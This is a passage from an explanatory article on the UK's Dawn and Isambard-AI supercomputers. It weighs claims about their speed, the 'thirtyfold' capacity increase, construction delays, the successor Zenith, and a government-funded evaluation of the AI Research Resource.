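He admitted that Intel had fewer large users than Nvidia and that Nvidia had "a ten-year headstart". For researchers, this probably meant fewer ready-made tools and more work to move existing AI programs to Dawn. But Intel's chips had one advantage for fusion research, because Aurora, a much larger supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses the same type of GPU. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Rob Akers of the UK Atomic Energy Authority called Aurora Dawn's "big sister"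 and hoped to work with the American laboratories using it.

### Was Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer?

Cambridge called Dawn "the UK's fastest artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputer". Data Center Dynamics thought this was "dubious", because Intel's own results showed 19 petaflops on the standard test, slightly below ARCHER2's 20. That speed would have put Dawn 41st in the world, two places behind ARCHER2.

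The standard test, Linpack, times a computer while it solves a huge set of equations. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. AI developers usually train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and Dawn's GPUs, unlike ARCHER2's CPUs, have special circuits for multiplying large grids of these shorter numbers. The two machines could therefore be almost equal on Linpack and very far apart on AI work. Data Center Dynamics acknowledged that the test did not measure AI performance, and added that Intel did not appear to have published figures that did.

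Later figures suggest that Dawn's AI performance is at most about 2 exaflops, roughly 100 times its Linpack speed. The University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025) gives a combined 23 exaflops for Dawn and Isambard-AI, of which Isambard-AI accounts for a little over 21. The exaflop figures are theoretical maximums, and real programs run more slowly.

Dawn is best compared with other British GPU systems. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, who were building Isambard-AI in Bristol, wrote in their April 2024 paper *Isambard-AI* that the largest of these systems before theirs had only "a few hundred previous generation GPUs each". Dawn had over a thousand newer GPUs, so Cambridge's claim was probably correct for AI, although nobody had published an AI benchmark to prove it.

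### Thirty times what?

DSIT and UKRI had used different baselines for the thirtyfold increase. In April 2025 the minister Feryal Clark gave a third baseline, telling MPs in a written answer that the two computers would increase "the UK's existing public compute capacity by thirty times" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Centres*, 2025).

The size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline and measure used. Isambard-AI's 200 petaflops and Dawn's 19 add up to 219, about 11 times ARCHER2's speed. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that a single cabinet of the machine can outperform ARCHER2. The main system has 12 cabinets, which suggests a similar increase of about 12 times.

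The other illustration is based on the number of chips. The two machines have 6,472 in total, so a thirtyfold increase implies a baseline of about 216 equally fast chips. The largest earlier British systems had a "few hundred" GPUs, so this roughly fits DSIT's comparison with the country's largest public AI tools. But those older GPUs were slower, so the increase in speed over a system with about 216 of them would have been more than thirtyfold.

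Neither illustration is an official calculation. The closest thing to one comes from McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who wrote that the 21 exaflops of 8-bit performance from Isambard-AI in Bristol alone represented "about a 30X increase" over everything previously available in the country. Their figure implies that all of Britain's earlier AI computers together had about 0.7 exaflops.

They did not list those earlier machines, but a rough calculation comes close to their thirtyfold figure. The compute review found that researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s. Nvidia rates each at up to 0.62 petaflops for 16-bit calculations, so 1,000 would provide up to 0.62 exaflops. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops is about 34 times that, and including other older GPUs in the baseline would bring the ratio nearer to 30.

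If the thirtyfold figure was calculated this way, it favours the new machine, because it compares Isambard-AI's 8-bit speed with the A100's 16-bit speed. The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating point calculations, so comparing each chip at its best is somewhat reasonable. But many developers still train models mainly with 16-bit numbers. At that precision Isambard-AI is about half as fast as it is at 8-bit, and the increase falls to about 17 times.

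The thirtyfold claim is defensible for AI work at low precision. Clark's version is the hardest to defend, because "public compute" would normally include ARCHER2 and other machines for scientific simulation. On 64-bit work, the two new computers fell well short of a thirtyfold increase over ARCHER2 alone. In 2025 the University of Bristol made the safer claim that Isambard-AI had more computing power than all other UK supercomputers combined.

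Simon McIntosh-Smith gave another similar figure in May 2024, when he said that the remaining GPUs would increase Isambard-AI's performance "by a factor of 32", quoted in Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK* (2024). He was comparing the finished machine, with 5,448 chips, to its own first phase, with 168, and not to the rest of the country.

### When Dawn opened

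When DSIT announced Dawn in November 2023, Calleja and Intel both described it as already operational, but DSIT expected it to be running within two months. In February 2024, when Dawn officially launched, insideHPC's *Dawn Rising* reported that it was "up and running". Data Center Dynamics reported that researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere were already using it.

In April 2026 an MP asked how much capacity each machine had at three points in time. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that in July 2024 Dawn was "not yet publicly operational", as Parallel Parliament records. It had a limited service with around 400 chips, about 40% of the total, for early users and for commissioning, when engineers test a new system and fix its faults.

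These accounts are compatible if the speakers meant different things by "operational". Cambridge had installed the hardware by November 2023, and it worked well enough to run Linpack. Some researchers could then use part of it. Opening a national service takes longer because the operators must also set up accounts, security, user support and a way to share out computing time. DSIT's two-month estimate was therefore reasonable for a machine with a few early users, but much too optimistic for one that researchers across the country could apply to use.

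It isn't clear exactly when Dawn reached that stage. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected it to go into production later in 2024. Narayan confirmed only that all 1,024 chips were in service by July 2025, when the government formally launched the AIRR.

### Isambard-AI's delay

DSIT's date of summer 2024 was ambitious for Isambard-AI, since Bristol had only just chosen HPE to build it. In July 2023, officials had begun asking supercomputer operators who could host a large AI system within 12 months. Bristol proposed 3,000 GPUs that month and had its first call with DSIT on 18 August. The department then asked for a five-megawatt machine, and HPE and Nvidia fitted 5,448 GPUs into it.

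The university saved time by using a prefabricated data centre instead of a conventional building. HPE supplied the modules, which stand in a car park at the National Composites Centre. The first arrived on trucks on 11 March 2024 and took 24 hours to assemble. By 26 March the team had switched on the 168 chips of the first phase and repeated the factory tests.

The rest took much longer. In their April 2024 paper, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full system by the end of that year, already later than DSIT's date. In May, Labmate Online reported that the first phase was officially online, and McIntosh-Smith expected the remaining 5,280 GPUs to arrive "later in the summer". But they were installed in early 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, switched on the complete machine on 17 July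 2025, and "real users" started in August.

Only 3% of Isambard-AI's chips were therefore running in summer 2024. The full machine was about a year late by DSIT's timetable and at least six months late by the university's own. The original schedule allowed almost no time for setbacks. The university does not explain the delay, but according to its timeline, the main site was being built in mid-2024, when DSIT had expected the computer to be working.

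Isambard-AI was still built quickly. The university says a supercomputer of this size typically takes three to five years from funding to deployment, and Isambard-AI took less than two. But a year's delay matters because the hardware ages quickly. Bristol expected the service to last only five or six years, and Salmon reports that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the Top500 and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

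### Dawn's second phase and Zenith

The tenfold second phase that Calleja hoped for in 2024 would have reached about 190 petaflops on Linpack, close to Isambard-AI and fast enough to rank in the world's top ten at the time. He qualified this with "if taken forward", but Data Center Dynamics wrote as though delivery that year was settled. Labour then shelved the £500 million meant for expanding the AIRR, and Cambridge never built the second phase.

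In January 2026 DSIT announced a smaller upgrade in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The £36 million upgrade would give Cambridge six times its existing AIRR capacity by spring 2026, using MI355X GPUs from AMD, another competitor of Nvidia. Dell would again supply the servers and StackHPC the software. DSIT and the university both described this as expanding Dawn.

In June 2026, the University of Cambridge launched a separate supercomputer called Zenith. The university calls it the UK's largest "AI-for-science platform", a single machine for both simulation and AI. In one early project, researchers retrained IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice, and made it more accurate. The university also developed a second computer, Sunrise, with the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Sunrise will simulate fusion plasmas and power plant materials, which is similar to the work the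 authority had planned for Dawn.

Calleja's original argument may still hold after the move from Intel to AMD. He had said that code written with Intel's oneAPI tools would also run on AMD systems, so researchers who used oneAPI should find it easier to move to Zenith. Those who wrote specifically for Intel's hardware will have more work, as CUDA users would.

The government has since gone further in this direction. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes plans for a £750 million AIRR supercomputer that would combine established hardware with newer designs. (This is separate from the Edinburgh computer, which has a similar budget.) DSIT would spend £400 million on specialised chips for inference (running trained models) and £350 million on established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. Calleja had suggested putting only a third of the country's hardware spending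 into competitors. The new computer's first part should open in early 2028.

### Is Dawn still running?

According to Cambridge University Hospitals' *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare*, Zenith "replaces Cambridge's previous supercomputer, DAWN". The hospital trust also refers to Dawn's work in the past tense. But when DSIT updated its document on the next supercomputer on 29 July 2026, after Zenith's launch, it still listed Dawn as part of the AIRR and described Zenith as "further capacity".

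DSIT is the better source, because it funds the AIRR and the hospital trust does not run either machine. Narayan had also told MPs in April that Dawn was still operating with all its chips. The trust may have meant that Zenith had taken over as Cambridge's main AI computer. Dawn's place in the November 2026 Top500 does not prove that it was still running then, since the list can carry forward old test results. Dawn was probably still in service in late July 2026, but it is less certain that it has remained so since.

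### The London Economics evaluation

DSIT paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to evaluate the AIRR, according to DSIT's *PS24280* (2025). The contract ran from February 2025 to March 2026, so it covered the last months of construction and about eight months of full service.

Salmon reports that the consultants called the speed and efficiency of the AIRR's set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. That is a fair comparison with other public projects, but Isambard-AI was late by DSIT's own dates.

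Universities were the heaviest users. The vast majority of users who answered a survey said the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to innovations, products or services.

These results are encouraging, but they rely heavily on users' self-reports. People who receive free computing time have good reason to praise it, and some would have done similar work on other machines. Eight months is also a short time for research to produce results, especially in medicine or energy.

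London Economics' count of 414 university projects is not a good measure of how much computing people did. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI for users who need anything from one GPU for an hour to thousands for months, and each user could count as one project. In January 2026 DSIT credited Dawn alone with over 350 projects, although Dawn has less than a tenth of the AIRR's AI performance.

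A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending across the UK's investments in AI compute, so the figure is not a measured return on the original £300 million.

Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated current demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of the UK's advanced compute demand. These figures are hard to reconcile if both are for the UK alone, because Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million GPU hours a year with every chip running constantly, which is less than 0.2% of even the lower estimate. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey probably over-represented people who already used the national machines, so the 15% may be too high.
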